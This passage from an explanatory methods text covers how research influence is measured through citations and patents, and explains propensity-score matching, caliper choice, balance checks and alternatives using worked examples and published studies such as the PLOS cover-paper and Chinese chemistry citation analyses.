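Research can also have influence through papers that never cite it directly. Onken and colleagues traced this by finding every paper that cited the NIGMS papers, then every paper that cited those. They also looked for patents that cited any of these three groups of papers.

| Generation | Papers | Share with a patent citation | Median years to first patent citation |
|---|---|---|---|
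| NIGMS-supported papers, 1980–1984 | 18,197 | 17.6% | 11 |
| Papers citing them | 760,516 | 16.7% | 6 |
| Papers citing those | 8,374,062 | 8.0% | 5 |

The patent shares for the later generations are low partly because many of those papers are recent, so the medians use only papers with at least 20 years of follow-up. In all, 334,908 patents cited at least one paper in the network. These patents protected 774 drug products, 72% of those with patent information in the US Food and Drug Administration's list.

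That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. The 18,197 papers lead to more than eight million within two steps, a network that includes a great deal of biomedical research, and another set of papers of the same size and age might reach most of the same drugs. Onken and colleagues had no control group, but they wanted to find outcomes worth investigating, not measure how much influence NIGMS had. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much credit a paper deserves for what happens several citations later.

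One drug the trace reached was Onpattro, the first approved drug based on small interfering RNA, which switches off particular genes. Two of its patents acknowledge an NIGMS grant, which is better evidence than a chain of citations. However, the grant began in 1985, so it can't have paid for the papers that started the trace. The acknowledgement is therefore evidence that NIGMS contributed to the drug, but much weaker evidence that those particular papers did.

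A matched study could trace controls in the same way and compare how many patents each group reaches. It would still need a rule for dividing credit, such as giving each of a work's *n* references a share of 1/*n*. A link through two works with 40 references each would then count for 1/1,600. This stops long chains from dominating, but the rule is arbitrary, and a different one could change the result.

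### Patent citations

Patent citations come from a different group of readers and can change when academic citations don't. Probst, Lohmann and colleagues studied a rule that from October 2014 required the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories to make their papers free to read within a year of publication (*The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development*, 2023). They compared the laboratories' papers with other papers in the same 20 journals, before and after the rule, using 352,721 articles published between 2012 and 2018. The share of laboratory papers that were free to read rose from about 60% to 90%, while the share for other papers changed little.

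After the rule, citations to laboratory papers in the body of patents rose by 42% on average relative to the other papers. Citations on the front pages of patents and in academic papers did not change significantly. Citations in the body are usually better evidence that an inventor knew the research, because inventors more often write them themselves, while lawyers and patent examiners add many of those on the front page. The increase came from patent holders with small portfolios, who cited the laboratories' papers 49% more. The rule had no detectable effect on citations by those with large portfolios.

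In journals that were already free to read, the change in patent citations was not statistically significant, as one would expect if access was the cause, though the estimates leaned in the same direction. If access was the cause, it raised patent citations without changing the research itself, so a study of patent citations should check whether category papers and controls are equally easy to obtain.

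Probst and colleagues' finding of no effect on academic citations is also relevant to preprints. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* found that papers with an arXiv version had more citations, even after outliers were removed, but warned that researchers who post preprints may be an unusual group. Probst and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that this explains the extra citations, although the two studies cover very different fields.

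Li and Bu (October 2026) examined links in the opposite direction, from papers to patents, in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*. They searched 189,073 AI-related biomedical articles and found 746 with a labelled patent in the reference list. They matched each of these with up to five controls on publication year, article type, topic and a propensity score.

In the main comparison, with three controls for each paper, the patent-citing papers had about 12% fewer scholarly citations than their controls but about 3% more citations from later patents. Both figures come from models of the logarithm of citations plus one. The directions were the same with one or five controls per paper. Adding the two kinds of citation together would hide the opposite directions. Li and Bu describe the results as associations, not effects. The estimated differences are also likely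 to be somewhat too small, because the screening would have missed controls whose patent references lacked a label.

Patent counts are also incomplete. Probst and colleagues point out that some firms rely on secrecy instead of patents, a practice that may be common among AI companies.

### What a citation shows

People cite papers to acknowledge a method they used, give background, criticise a claim or show that they know the literature. Each of these citations counts equally in a citation count.

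Ratul and colleagues measured how AI papers use their references. They analyzed 2,005,387 citations from 15 conferences and journals, counting each reference in a paper as one citation, however often the text mentioned it. The citing paper mentioned 69.2% of its references only once and 15.9% three or more times. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the cited work as central to the citing paper in about one in four citations, for example because it was the basis of the paper's approach, the source of a dataset or a method compared with the paper's own.

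The mention counts are fairly objective, but the one-in-four figure is less certain. Six researchers checked 510 citations and agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.46. The model matched their labels 82% of the time. If a quarter of the human labels were also positive, always answering "no" would have matched about 75% of them.

A central role doesn't imply approval either. A paper that introduces a popular benchmark is cited by everyone who runs it, and a method can be cited for years as a baseline that newer methods outperform. Both are kinds of influence, but a funder may value them differently from an idea that others develop further.

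Outright criticism seems to be rare, at least when papers cite patents. Li and Bu had three language models classify 1,544 mentions of patents, and most were neutral. Of the mentions that gave background, 92% were neutral, while 56% of those that described using or adopting the technology were supportive. Critical mentions were too few to include in their statistical model of attitudes. Researchers may be more willing to criticise one another's papers than patents, so these proportions may not apply when papers cite other papers.

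Perfunctory citations matter less to a comparison if they make up the same share of each group's total, because they then don't change which total is larger. But the shares can differ. If 10% of a category paper's 40 citations involve three or more mentions, and 20% of its control's 30 do, the category paper has more citations overall but only four that show sustained use, compared with the control's six. Researchers can now cheaply check for such differences across a whole study. Ratul and colleagues paid $619 to judge all two million citations with the model, and counting mentions doesn't require a model.

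### Citation habits and AI-assisted writing

Authors also tend to cite papers that are already famous, which makes an early lead grow for reasons unrelated to the work. Language models may strengthen this habit. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) removed the references from the opening pages of 166 machine learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing references from memory, without a search tool. About 64% of the suggested references existed, and their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the original references. The preference for highly cited papers remained after controlling for publication year, title length, number of authors and venue. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave similar results.

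The experiment tested only what models suggest, so it doesn't show how often authors use the suggestions. The models are also old, and a current one with a search tool might find recent and little-known papers more easily. Even so, if authors accept such suggestions often enough, papers that are already well known will gain citations faster than they used to. The first two years after a 2021 paper's publication ended around the time ChatGPT appeared, while authors could use such tools throughout the same period for a 2024 paper. Counting citations over equal periods does not remove this difference, so controls should come from the same months as the category papers.

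## Building a control group with propensity scores

The most direct way to build a control group is to match each category paper with an outside paper that shares its main traits. Anyone can inspect the pairs, but a long list of traits leaves too few of them, so researchers usually match on a propensity score instead. This allows many more matches, but two papers with the same score can still be quite different, and statisticians disagree about how much that matters.

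### Matching paper by paper

*Contribution of Genome-Wide Association Studies to Scientific Research* (Mansiaux and Carrat, 2012) used plain matching to compare two kinds of genetic research. A genome-wide association study scans a very large number of genetic variants for links to a disease or trait. A candidate-gene study tests only particular genes that researchers already have a hypothesis about. Whether the scans produced useful knowledge was controversial, and the paper used citations as an indirect measure of it.

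They selected 211 genome-wide studies published from 2005 to 2009 in *Nature*, *Science* and leading journals in genetics and general medicine. For each one, they searched the same journals for candidate-gene studies of the same disease or trait from the same year. They picked the study closest in publication month and journal impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers).

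| Average per paper | Genome-wide studies | Candidate-gene studies |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after one year | 69.1 | 38.7 |
| Citations after two years | 85.3 | 45.6 |
| Citations relative to expectation, one year | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Citations relative to expectation, two years | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The last two rows divide each paper's citations by the number expected for its journal, year and type. All four differences were highly significant.

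Within each pair, the two journals' impact factors differed by only 1.5 points on average, but the standard deviation was 15.9, so in many pairs one paper must have appeared in a much more prestigious journal than the other. Citations relative to expectation largely correct for this difference, because they compare each paper with others in its own journal. On that measure, the genome-wide studies still scored almost twice as high.

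The shortage of controls is harder to fix. Mansiaux and Carrat matched only 97 of the 211 genome-wide studies, so their result doesn't cover the other 114. The 97 matches came from just 62 candidate-gene studies, but the main test treated the pairs as independent, which makes the result look somewhat more certain than it is. Of those 62 studies, 23 followed up earlier genome-wide findings. This is evidence that genome-wide studies were influential, but it also means that some of the controls might not have existed without them.

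### From many covariates to one score

Mansiaux and Carrat ran short of controls with only a few traits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Study on the impact and attention of cover papers for PLOS journals*, wanted to match on 12. They had 23,486 possible controls for 594 papers that had featured on a journal's cover. With five journals, ten publication years and the other ten covariates split into just two groups each, there would have been

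5 × 10 × 2¹⁰ = 51,200

kinds of paper, more than twice the number of possible controls. Most cover papers might still have found a match, because papers cluster in the common kinds. But two groups per covariate is very crude.

The propensity score replaces all these kinds with one number. For a paper with covariates *x*, it is

*e*(*x*) = Pr(in category | *x*).

A small example illustrates Rosenbaum and Rubin's proof that this number is enough. Suppose that 40 papers all have a score of 0.25, and that 12 are older papers by well-known authors and 28 are newer papers by little-known authors. Each paper has a one-in-four chance of belonging to the category, so we should expect 3 of the 12 and 7 of the 28 to belong. Older papers then make up 3 of the 10 papers in the category and 9 of the 30 outside it, which is 30% of both groups.

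The general argument uses Bayes' rule. Among papers with the same score *e*,

Pr(*x* | in category, *e*) = Pr(in category | *x*, *e*) × Pr(*x* | *e*) / Pr(in category | *e*).

Both probabilities of being in the category equal *e*, so they cancel and leave Pr(*x* | *e*). Among papers with the same score, the covariates therefore have the same distribution inside the category as outside it. This applies only to covariates that went into the score. It also applies only to groups, so a pair drawn from the 40 papers could easily consist of an older paper and a newer one.

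Researchers don't know the true score, so they estimate it, usually with a logistic regression:

log[*e* / (1 − *e*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of being in the category. The regression finds the coefficients that make the observed memberships most probable. *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training* (Zeng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also included the square of each covariate, which lets the log-odds follow a curve instead of a straight line.

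A model that predicts category membership better isn't necessarily better for matching. If it separated the two groups perfectly, every category paper would score near 1 and every outside paper near 0, so there would be no matches.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers have fitted a model to a large pool of papers and found that

log[*e* / (1 − *e*)] = −4 + *t* + 0.5*r*,

where *t* is the number of years after 2020 in which the paper came out and *r* is its authors' earlier citations in hundreds. The table shows six category papers (C1 to C6) and ten candidates from outside (O1 to O10).

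| Paper | Year | Authors' earlier citations | Log-odds | Score | Citations in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2023 | 200 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 24 |
| C2 | 2023 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 40 |
| C3 | 2022 | 300 | −0.50 | 0.38 | 22 |
| C4 | 2022 | 550 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 34 |
| C5 | 2021 | 400 | −1.00 | 0.27 | 20 |
| C6 | 2023 | 800 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 90 |
| O1 | 2021 | 600 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 30 |
| O2 | 2023 | 220 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 16 |
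| O3 | 2023 | 380 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 33 |
| O4 | 2022 | 280 | −0.60 | 0.35 | 18 |
| O5 | 2022 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 30 |
| O6 | 2021 | 420 | −0.90 | 0.29 | 19 |
| O7 | 2021 | 100 | −2.50 | 0.08 | 5 |
| O8 | 2021 | 40 | −2.80 | 0.06 | 3 |
| O9 | 2022 | 60 | −1.70 | 0.15 | 6 |
| O10 | 2021 | 200 | −2.00 | 0.12 | 10 |

The category papers average 38.3 citations and the candidates 17, so the raw gap is 21.3.

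The researchers first set a caliper, the largest difference in log-odds they will accept between a paper and its control. A common rule, which the biostatistician Peter Austin proposed in 2011, is to use a fifth of the standard deviation of the log-odds. The standard deviation here is 1.48, so the caliper is 0.30.

They then go down the list and match each category paper with the nearest candidate that is still unmatched. C1 gets O1, C2 gets O3, C3 gets O4 and C5 gets O6. The nearest candidate to C4 is O3, but it is already matched with C2, so C4 gets O5, which is 0.25 away. C6 gets no match because even its nearest candidate is 2.1 away.

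Next comes the balance check, which doesn't use the citations in the last column. For each covariate, the researchers calculate the standardised mean difference,

SMD = (category mean − control mean) / *s*, where *s* = √[(*s*₁² + *s*₀²) / 2].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the covariate's standard deviations in the category and in the outside pool. Researchers often use the standard deviations from before matching even when they compute the SMD after matching, so that any change in the SMD comes from the means. A common target is an SMD between −0.1 and 0.1, which Zeng and colleagues met.

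| Covariate | SMD before matching | SMD after matching on the score | SMD after also requiring the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication year | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Authors' earlier citations | 0.80 | −0.33 | 0.05 |

The first attempt fails on both covariates, mainly because of the pair with identical scores. C1 came out in 2023 and its authors had 200 earlier citations, while O1 came out in 2021 and its authors had 600. In the model, the extra citations of O1's authors exactly offset its earlier date. When the researchers also require controls to come from the same year, they match C1 with O2 instead, and both covariates pass.

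Only now do they calculate the matched difference. If *n* category papers have controls, and paper *i* has *mᵢ* of them, it is

*D* = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ [*Yᵢ* − (sum of its controls' citations) / *mᵢ*],

where *Yᵢ* is the paper's own citations. The five differences are 8, 7, 4, 4 and 1, so *D* is 4.8. With the original match for C1, the first difference would have been −6 and *D* would have been 2. One bad match in five therefore changes the estimate by more than half, and fixing it after seeing the citations would have let the researchers choose the answer they preferred.

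The example leaves out two choices. Matching with replacement lets several category papers share a control. Under the original rule, C2 and C4 would both get O3. Without replacement, the result can depend on the order of matching. Matching C4 before C2 would have paired C4 with O3 and left C2 without a control. Replacement avoids this and gives every category paper its closest match, but the result may then depend heavily on a few controls that are each matched to many papers.

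Researchers can also match each category paper with more than one control. If citation counts are independent and have variance σ² in both groups, the difference between a paper's count and the mean of its *m* controls has variance σ²(1 + 1/*m*). A second control reduces this variance from 2σ² to 1.5σ², but a fourth only reduces it from 1.33σ² to 1.25σ². Each extra control is also usually a worse match than the last, so it is rarely worth using more than three or four.

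### Cover papers at PLOS

Chen and colleagues applied these steps to papers published from 2008 to 2017 in five open-access PLOS journals, to test whether papers featured on a journal's cover received more citations. Editors choose cover papers partly for a striking image, but they may also favour important or surprising work.

The 12 covariates were the journal, the year, the numbers of authors, affiliations, countries, references, pages and keywords, the lengths of the title and abstract, whether the paper had funding, and whether it had international co-authors. Matching on page and reference counts is more defensible here than in a comparison of subjects, because a paper is normally finished before the editors pick a cover, so their choice doesn't affect either count.

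Chen and colleagues matched each cover paper to its two nearest neighbours within a caliper, and found 1,170 controls for 590 of the 594 cover papers. The main imbalance that can be worked out from their counts is in the mix of journals. Each journal has about one cover a month, however many papers it publishes, so the smallest journal, *PLOS Biology*, was heavily over-represented among cover papers.

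| Journal | Share of all cover papers | Share of all other papers | Share of matched cover papers | Share of matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS Biology* | 19.9% | 7.9% | 19.5% | 18.5% |
| *PLOS Computational Biology* | 20.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| *PLOS Genetics* | 20.2% | 25.4% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| *PLOS Neglected Tropical Diseases* | 19.7% | 22.8% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| *PLOS Pathogens* | 20.2% | 24.1% | 20.3% | 20.6% |

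The SMD for the share of papers from *PLOS Biology* works out to about 0.35 before matching and 0.03 after. The other covariates were also close after matching. Both groups had a median of six authors, 14 pages and four affiliations, and the median number of references was 57 for cover papers and 58 for controls. Funding supported 92.9% of the cover papers and 93.3% of the controls.

Chen and colleagues also tested each covariate for a significant difference between the groups and found none, with *P* values from 0.48 to almost 1. Such tests are a weaker check than the SMD because a *P* value also depends on the number of papers. Randomly removing half the papers would usually raise the *P* values without making the groups more alike.

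Before matching, the median cover paper had 60 citations and the median other paper had 45. After matching, the medians were 59 and 51, so the gap fell from 15 citations to eight. The gap probably narrowed partly because *PLOS Biology* papers attract more citations than papers in most of the other journals, whether or not they appear on the cover. The remaining gap was statistically significant. In a regression on the matched papers, using the logarithm of citations plus one, cover papers had about 16% more citations (*P* = 0.025).

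The citation result hardly depended on the number of controls. With one, three or four controls per cover paper, the control median was 49 or 50. The researchers also tried two methods that average over many nearby papers, but rejected them because the covariates didn't balance. Attention outside academia showed a larger difference. Cover papers from 2011 onwards had a median of 12 on a score based on mentions in places such as social media and blogs, while their controls had a median of five.

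Chen and colleagues call the association with citations weak and do not claim that covers cause citations. Their covariates did not include the authors' reputation or the novelty of the work, and editors may well have considered both when choosing covers.

### When there are too few controls

The PLOS study had about 40 possible controls for every cover paper. Many studies have far fewer, at least with propensity scores close to those of the treated group, and reusing controls can hide the shortage.

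*The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) compared researchers who had a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation with unsuccessful applicants. Each observation was one researcher in one year. The study matched observations only within the same year and field, using a propensity score and the average grade reviewers had given the researcher's proposals. In the year after funding, funded researchers had roughly 70% more citations than their controls.

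The matched groups were well balanced on average. Funded researchers had a mean propensity score of 0.819 and their controls 0.813, and the mean grades were 3.93 and 3.90 on a six-point scale. But the main analysis matched 43,936 funded observations from a sample of 63,680, so the sample had fewer than half as many unfunded observations as funded ones. Heyard and Hottenrott therefore had to match with replacement, and they used one control 213 times.

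They write that about a tenth of the controls were used very frequently. But their published counts add up to the number of matched pairs, so they seem to be counts of pairs rather than controls. On that reading, 4,684 pairs used controls that appeared more than 100 times each. Dividing 4,684 by 213 and by 101 shows that only 22 to 46 observations could have served as the controls in those pairs. So more than a tenth of the pairs depended on a few dozen observations, some of which may be the same researcher in different years.

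A simple formula shows how much information is lost. If control *j* appears *wⱼ* times, the effective number of controls is

*n*ₑ = (Σ*wⱼ*)² / Σ*wⱼ*².

For example, if 100 pairs use one control 50 times and 50 others once each, *n*ₑ is 10,000 / 2,550, or about four. The Swiss counts imply an effective number between roughly 800 and 1,800, which is a small fraction of 43,936. That is still plenty for an average, and Heyard and Hottenrott corrected their standard errors for the repeated controls.

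Cumming (2026), in *The Revenue of Finance Journals*, had a much smaller pool of possible controls. He studied ten finance journals that the publisher Elsevier had linked in a network, and had 16 other finance journals to match them with. His outcome was revenue, not citations, but the matching problem is the same. Five of the ten journals were matched to the same control, the *Pacific-Basin Finance Journal*, four to a second journal, and one to a third. The effective number of controls is 100 / (25 + 16 + 1), or about 2.4. Cumming describes the matching as without replacement, but his list of pairs shows the repeats.

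Several of the matches were also poor. *Finance Research Letters* had a score of 0.63, while its control had 0.51. The *Pacific-Basin Finance Journal* also published almost three times as many papers a year after 2018 as before. The network's estimated effect on the logarithm of revenue was 0.89 in the full sample, but 0.47 and no longer significant in the matched sample. With so few controls, nobody can tell whether the smaller estimate is more accurate or just reflects the history of one journal. Cumming relied mainly on another method, which weights all 16 controls so that their average resembles each network journal before the network began.

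These are failures of overlap, which a histogram of the scores in each group will usually show. Zeng and colleagues removed observations outside the shared range before matching. A caliper then removes any others that have no close neighbour.

However, dropping papers changes what the comparison measures. In the worked example, dropping C6, which had 90 citations, lowers the category average from 38.3 to 28. The matched difference of 4.8 applies only to the five papers that have counterparts outside the category. In a real study, the dropped papers may be the most typical of the category, or those by its best-known authors. Researchers should report how many papers they dropped and how many citations those papers had.

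### The argument against matching on the score

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argued that matching on the score often makes the groups less alike. They start from two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, researchers assign treatments at random across the whole sample, which leaves chance differences between the groups. In a fully blocked experiment, researchers first sort units into sets with the same covariates and then assign treatments at random within each set, so the groups are always identical on those covariates.

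Matching on the propensity score approximates the first experiment, while matching on the covariates approximates the second. For example, C1 and O1 match perfectly on the score, although they differ by two years and 400 earlier citations. In a large sample, other pairs will tend to have the opposite mismatch, so the errors will roughly cancel, but in a small sample they may not.

King and Nielsen also described a paradox in which a researcher who keeps narrowing the caliper to be careful may end up with worse balance as well as less data. At first, narrowing the caliper discards the worst matches and improves balance. Once the remaining pairs all have nearly equal scores, the small differences that are left are a poor guide to which pairs are really alike, so narrowing it further is much like deleting pairs at random. This tends to worsen balance because smaller groups differ more by chance.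 Suppose that the authors' earlier citations have a standard deviation of 200. The difference between the averages of two random groups then has a standard error of 28 with 100 papers in each group, and 57 with 25 in each.

The remaining imbalance also makes the result depend more on the statistical model researchers fit afterwards. If several plausible models give different answers, researchers can choose the answer they like, perhaps without realising it. King and Nielsen recommended other matching methods but did not reject propensity scores for purposes besides matching.

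The main replies accept the mathematics but dispute how often the problem arises. Ripollone and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of the Propensity Score Matching Paradox in Pharmacoepidemiology*, looked for the paradox in insurance records of patients taking different drugs. Imbalance did increase as they discarded more pairs. But calipers of the usual width stopped the discarding near the point of lowest imbalance, and the matched groups were more alike than the original ones. Ben Jann, a sociologist, argued in a 2017 talk that the criticism applies mainly to one-to-one matching that discards much of the data, and that averaging over many nearby controls avoids most of the problem.

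The balance check is another safeguard. It revealed the bad pair in the worked example, and it would also reveal a caliper that had become too narrow. But it only compares averages, so mismatches in opposite directions can cancel out. That matters if citations depend on a combination of covariates, for example if having a famous author increases citations much more for a new paper than for an old one.

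King and Nielsen seem to be right that the score alone is a poor way to choose individual pairs. Their objection applies much less to the common compromise of matching exactly on the few most important covariates and using the score for the rest. Heyard and Hottenrott did this with year and field. Zeng and colleagues used the score only to set the caliper, then chose the control within that caliper whose covariates were closest. For citation studies, publication date is the obvious trait to match closely, because it strongly affects citations and there are usually many papers from the same months.

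### Alternatives

Coarsened exact matching, which Iacus, King and Porro set out in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking* (2012), is plain matching with broader groups. Researchers divide each covariate into bands, put papers with the same combination of bands into a cell, and keep only the cells that contain both category papers and outside papers. They then compare the two groups within each cell and average the differences, weighting each cell by its number of category papers.

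If the researchers in the worked example use single years and divide the authors' earlier citations at 250, 450 and 700, they get the same five pairs as the corrected score matching, and so the same matched difference of 4.8. C6 drops out because no other paper shares its cell. The choice of bands limits how far apart two matched papers can be, which is an advantage over the score.

But the boundaries are arbitrary. If the lowest one moves from 250 to 210, C1 loses its control, O2 becomes a second control for C2, and the matched difference rises to 6.1. The method also has the same shortage as plain matching when there are many covariates, so it suits a study with four or five important ones better than one with twelve.

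Weighting, which Bornmann and colleagues used in their comparison of fields, keeps every outside paper but counts some more than others. To make the outside group resemble the category, each outside paper gets the weight

*w* = *e* / (1 − *e*).

A paper with a score of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.11. Weighting uses the whole pool and doesn't require choosing an order in which to match papers.

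Weighting deals badly with poor overlap. In the example, the weighted average of the ten candidates is 26.1 citations, 12.3 below the category's average of 38.3. Most of that gap comes from C6, which no candidate resembles. Matching excluded C6, but weighting keeps it, and researchers may not notice the problem unless they check balance again. Outside papers with scores near 1 also cause trouble, because a paper with a score of 0.99 would count 99 times as much as one with a score of 0.5. Researchers often cap such weights or remove the papers, which again changes the group that the result describes.

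A further alternative is to match on what the papers say. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two papers with embeddings *u* and *v*, a common measure of similarity is the cosine,

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Researchers can match each category paper to the outside paper with the highest cosine, or first require the same year and a similar score.

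*Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching* (Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen, 2020) applies a related idea to test whether the perceived gender of a paper's authors affects its citations in international relations. Men and women may write on different topics, so the study matched papers on their topics, estimated from the text, and on the probability of the treatment (perceived gender) given the text. Matching on text makes sense here because the same text could have had a male or a female author.

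Text matching is much riskier when the category is defined by subject. The text then largely determines whether a paper belongs, so a score based on embeddings may separate the two groups almost perfectly and leave little or no overlap. The closest papers outside the category are also likely to include some that belong in it but that the labelling rule missed, and the rest will be closely related to it.

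Embeddings could still help with features other than subject. For example, researchers might want to match a paper that introduces a benchmark with another benchmark paper, since people tend to cite benchmarks and theorems for different reasons. A language model can label each paper's type from its abstract, and researchers can then match exactly on that label without having to match on subject.

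## Differences that matching leaves behind

A matched comparison can be wrong even when its covariates are well balanced. Researchers may have matched on a trait that the category itself changes, or left out a confounder. A balance check reveals neither mistake, because it covers only the covariates used in the match.

### Which traits belong in the match

It is usually safe to match on traits fixed before a paper existed, such as its authors' earlier citations, their institution and the date. Earlier citations are an exception when an author has already worked in the category for, say, ten years. If the category does attract citations, some of hers came from working in it. Matching then pairs her with someone who reached the same total without that advantage, perhaps by writing better papers, so the comparison understates the category's effect.

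Early citations and press attention come after the choice of subject, so matching on them can hide part of the subject's effect, just as matching on length or journal can. Suppose papers in the category receive 12 citations in their first year and 36 over three years, while comparable papers outside it receive 10 and 30. Controls matched on 12 first-year citations will also tend to reach about 36, so the gap of six disappears. Matching on press attention also hides part of the effect if journalists like the subject and their articles bring in readers.

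Venue is the hardest difference to handle. Suppose 100 category papers and 100 controls are alike on every trait fixed in advance. Suppose also that papers at a leading conference average 40 citations and papers elsewhere average 10, whatever their subject.

| | Category papers | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| At the leading conference | 60 | 30 |
| Elsewhere | 40 | 70 |
| Average citations | 28 | 19 |

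The matched difference is 9, but it falls to zero if the researchers also match on venue. If the conference accepts more category papers because of their subject, a funder choosing between subjects should use the difference of 9. The zero means only that category papers do no better than other papers at the same venue.

Matching on venue can also create a gap. Suppose instead that each group has 100 papers, half of them strong and half weak, and that strong papers receive 40 citations and weak ones 10, wherever they appear. Both groups average 25. A conference accepts every strong paper, plus half the weak category papers because their subject is fashionable. Its 75 category papers then average 30 citations and its 50 controls average 40, while papers elsewhere average 10 in both groups. Matching on venue therefore puts the category an average of 7.5 citations behind its controls, although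 subject has no effect on citations.

Venue is still the right covariate when the treatment comes after publication, as with the PLOS cover papers, or when the question is about papers at the same venue. It can also reasonably stand in for quality if editors and reviewers don't favor or disfavor papers because of their subject. A study that takes all its papers from a few conferences has already partly matched on venue, because every paper passed review at one of them.

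### What remained between fields

Bornmann and colleagues balanced 13 factors in their comparison of ten fields. Before weighting, the fields' average citation counts ranged from 4.2 in petroleum engineering to 42.2 in immunology, a difference of 38. After weighting, they ranged from 18.4 to 40.7, a difference of 22. The gap between immunology and spectroscopy fell from 22 citations to two.

Petroleum engineering accounts for most of the narrowing in the overall range. Without that field, the range falls only from 22 citations to 20, because artificial intelligence becomes the highest field while the others move closer together. The narrowing is clearer when the papers are sorted into four broad areas, such as natural sciences and social sciences, where the range falls from 22 citations to 12.

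Bornmann and colleagues conclude that the attributes they measured do not capture everything about a field. They accept that the remaining differences might disappear with more covariates. Apart from citations, they had no measure of a paper's quality, such as a peer's assessment.

Bornmann and colleagues also adjusted for journal impact factor, which may have made the remaining gaps between fields too small. The average impact factor was 0.2 in petroleum engineering and 3.7 in immunology, and the adjustment brought every field to 1.4 or 1.5. But an impact factor is an average of citations, and it is high partly because researchers in a field cite a lot, so equalising it probably removes some of the difference under study. Bornmann and colleagues mention the objection that this is circular, but keep the factor because a journal's reputation predicts citations so well. Since the adjustment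 also leaves out quality, which could make the gaps too large, the remaining gaps could be wrong in either direction.

### Chinese chemistry papers

In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2023) tried harder to hold quality constant. They asked whether US researchers cite chemistry papers from China less than those from other foreign countries. In a sample of about 659,000 papers from 2000 to 2018, Chinese papers averaged 0.94 citations from US papers, compared with 1.92 for the others.

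| Adjusted for | Shortfall of Chinese papers in US citations |
|---|---|
| Number of authors | 48% |
| Number of authors and publication year | 34% |
| Number of authors, publication year and journal | 24% |

Publication year is a straightforward confounder, because the Chinese papers are newer on average. The journal is an example of the venue problem. Adjusting for it is right if Chinese papers appear in lesser journals because the work is weaker, but it hides part of the disadvantage if editors undervalue Chinese work. The shortfall would drop from 34% to 24% in either case.

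Qiu and colleagues then studied elite chemists outside the US, defined as the top 1% by number of papers in 31 leading journals. They used coarsened exact matching on the journal, the publication year, the number of authors, the year of the lead scientist's doctorate and the paper's citations from outside the US. In that citation count, they counted each Chinese citation of a Chinese paper as about a third of a citation (18.5 / 56), because 56% of all citations to Chinese chemistry papers came from China, compared with the 18.5% expected from China's share of publications. A Chinese paper with 30 citations from China and 10 from other countries outside the US would therefore have a count of about 20.

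This produced 6,905 Chinese papers and 9,287 controls. For each one, the researchers listed later US papers on closely related topics and checked what share cited it. The usual rate was 3.2%, and the rate for Chinese papers was 28% lower, or about 0.9 percentage points. The 28% isn't directly comparable with the 24% above, because only 14% of the US papers that cited the matched papers were on the lists of related work.

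Citations from outside the US come after publication, so matching on them breaks the rule that the traits used must be fixed in advance. Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too small. If neglect in the US also reduces a Chinese paper's citations elsewhere, the procedure will pair the paper with a weaker control. The discount remained when they repeated the analysis without home citations, with home citations at full value, and with no matching on citations.

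Qiu and colleagues have several reasons for thinking that quality doesn't explain the remaining discount. A paper's quality doesn't depend on who reads it, yet US researchers with Chinese names showed no significant discount. Chinese scientists who had trained in the US faced about half the usual discount. Scientists with Chinese names who worked in third countries faced none, which is evidence against ethnic prejudice. Qiu and colleagues think that US researchers may be less aware of work from China because scientists there have weaker links to US researchers' networks.

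The argument about readers is the best of these, but there is little evidence for it. The estimated discount among US researchers with Chinese names was still 0.46 percentage points, about half the average discount, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

Another check is only partly reassuring. Qiu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other leading chemistry nations in China's place. None had a significant discount, but Switzerland had a premium of 74% and Germany one of 59%. US chemists may favour Swiss and German work that much. If they don't, the matching left large differences in quality between countries, which could also have affected China's estimate, because Swiss and German papers were among the possible controls for Chinese ones. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in citation potential may remain.

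### Papers that influencers share

*Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) covers over 8,000 machine learning papers that two popular accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, shared on X. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their controls. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The paper's summary describes the medians as two to three times higher, although AK's ratio is 1.7.

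The controls matched the shared papers on year, venue, open access, number of authors, and measures of the authors' standing, and they had similar titles and abstracts. Weissburg and colleagues conclude that sharing by influencers brings citations, but influencers may instead be good at spotting papers that people would have cited anyway.

To test for this, they compared the scores that conference reviewers had given the papers. Of the 7,222 pairs, 939 had scores, and these showed no significant difference. But reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of quality and may not capture what attracts an influencer. For example, a paper that releases a useful model can excite thousands of people even if its reviewers were not impressed.

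Some of the matching also looks loose. For example, the study offers a paper on how much training data language models memorise and one on data augmentation as a good match. Author citation totals came from Semantic Scholar, apparently as of when the team collected the data, so they would include citations the papers earned after being shared. Venue is also a doubtful covariate. Half of the papers were tweeted within a day of appearing as preprints, often before any conference had accepted them, so the publicity might have affected where they were published.

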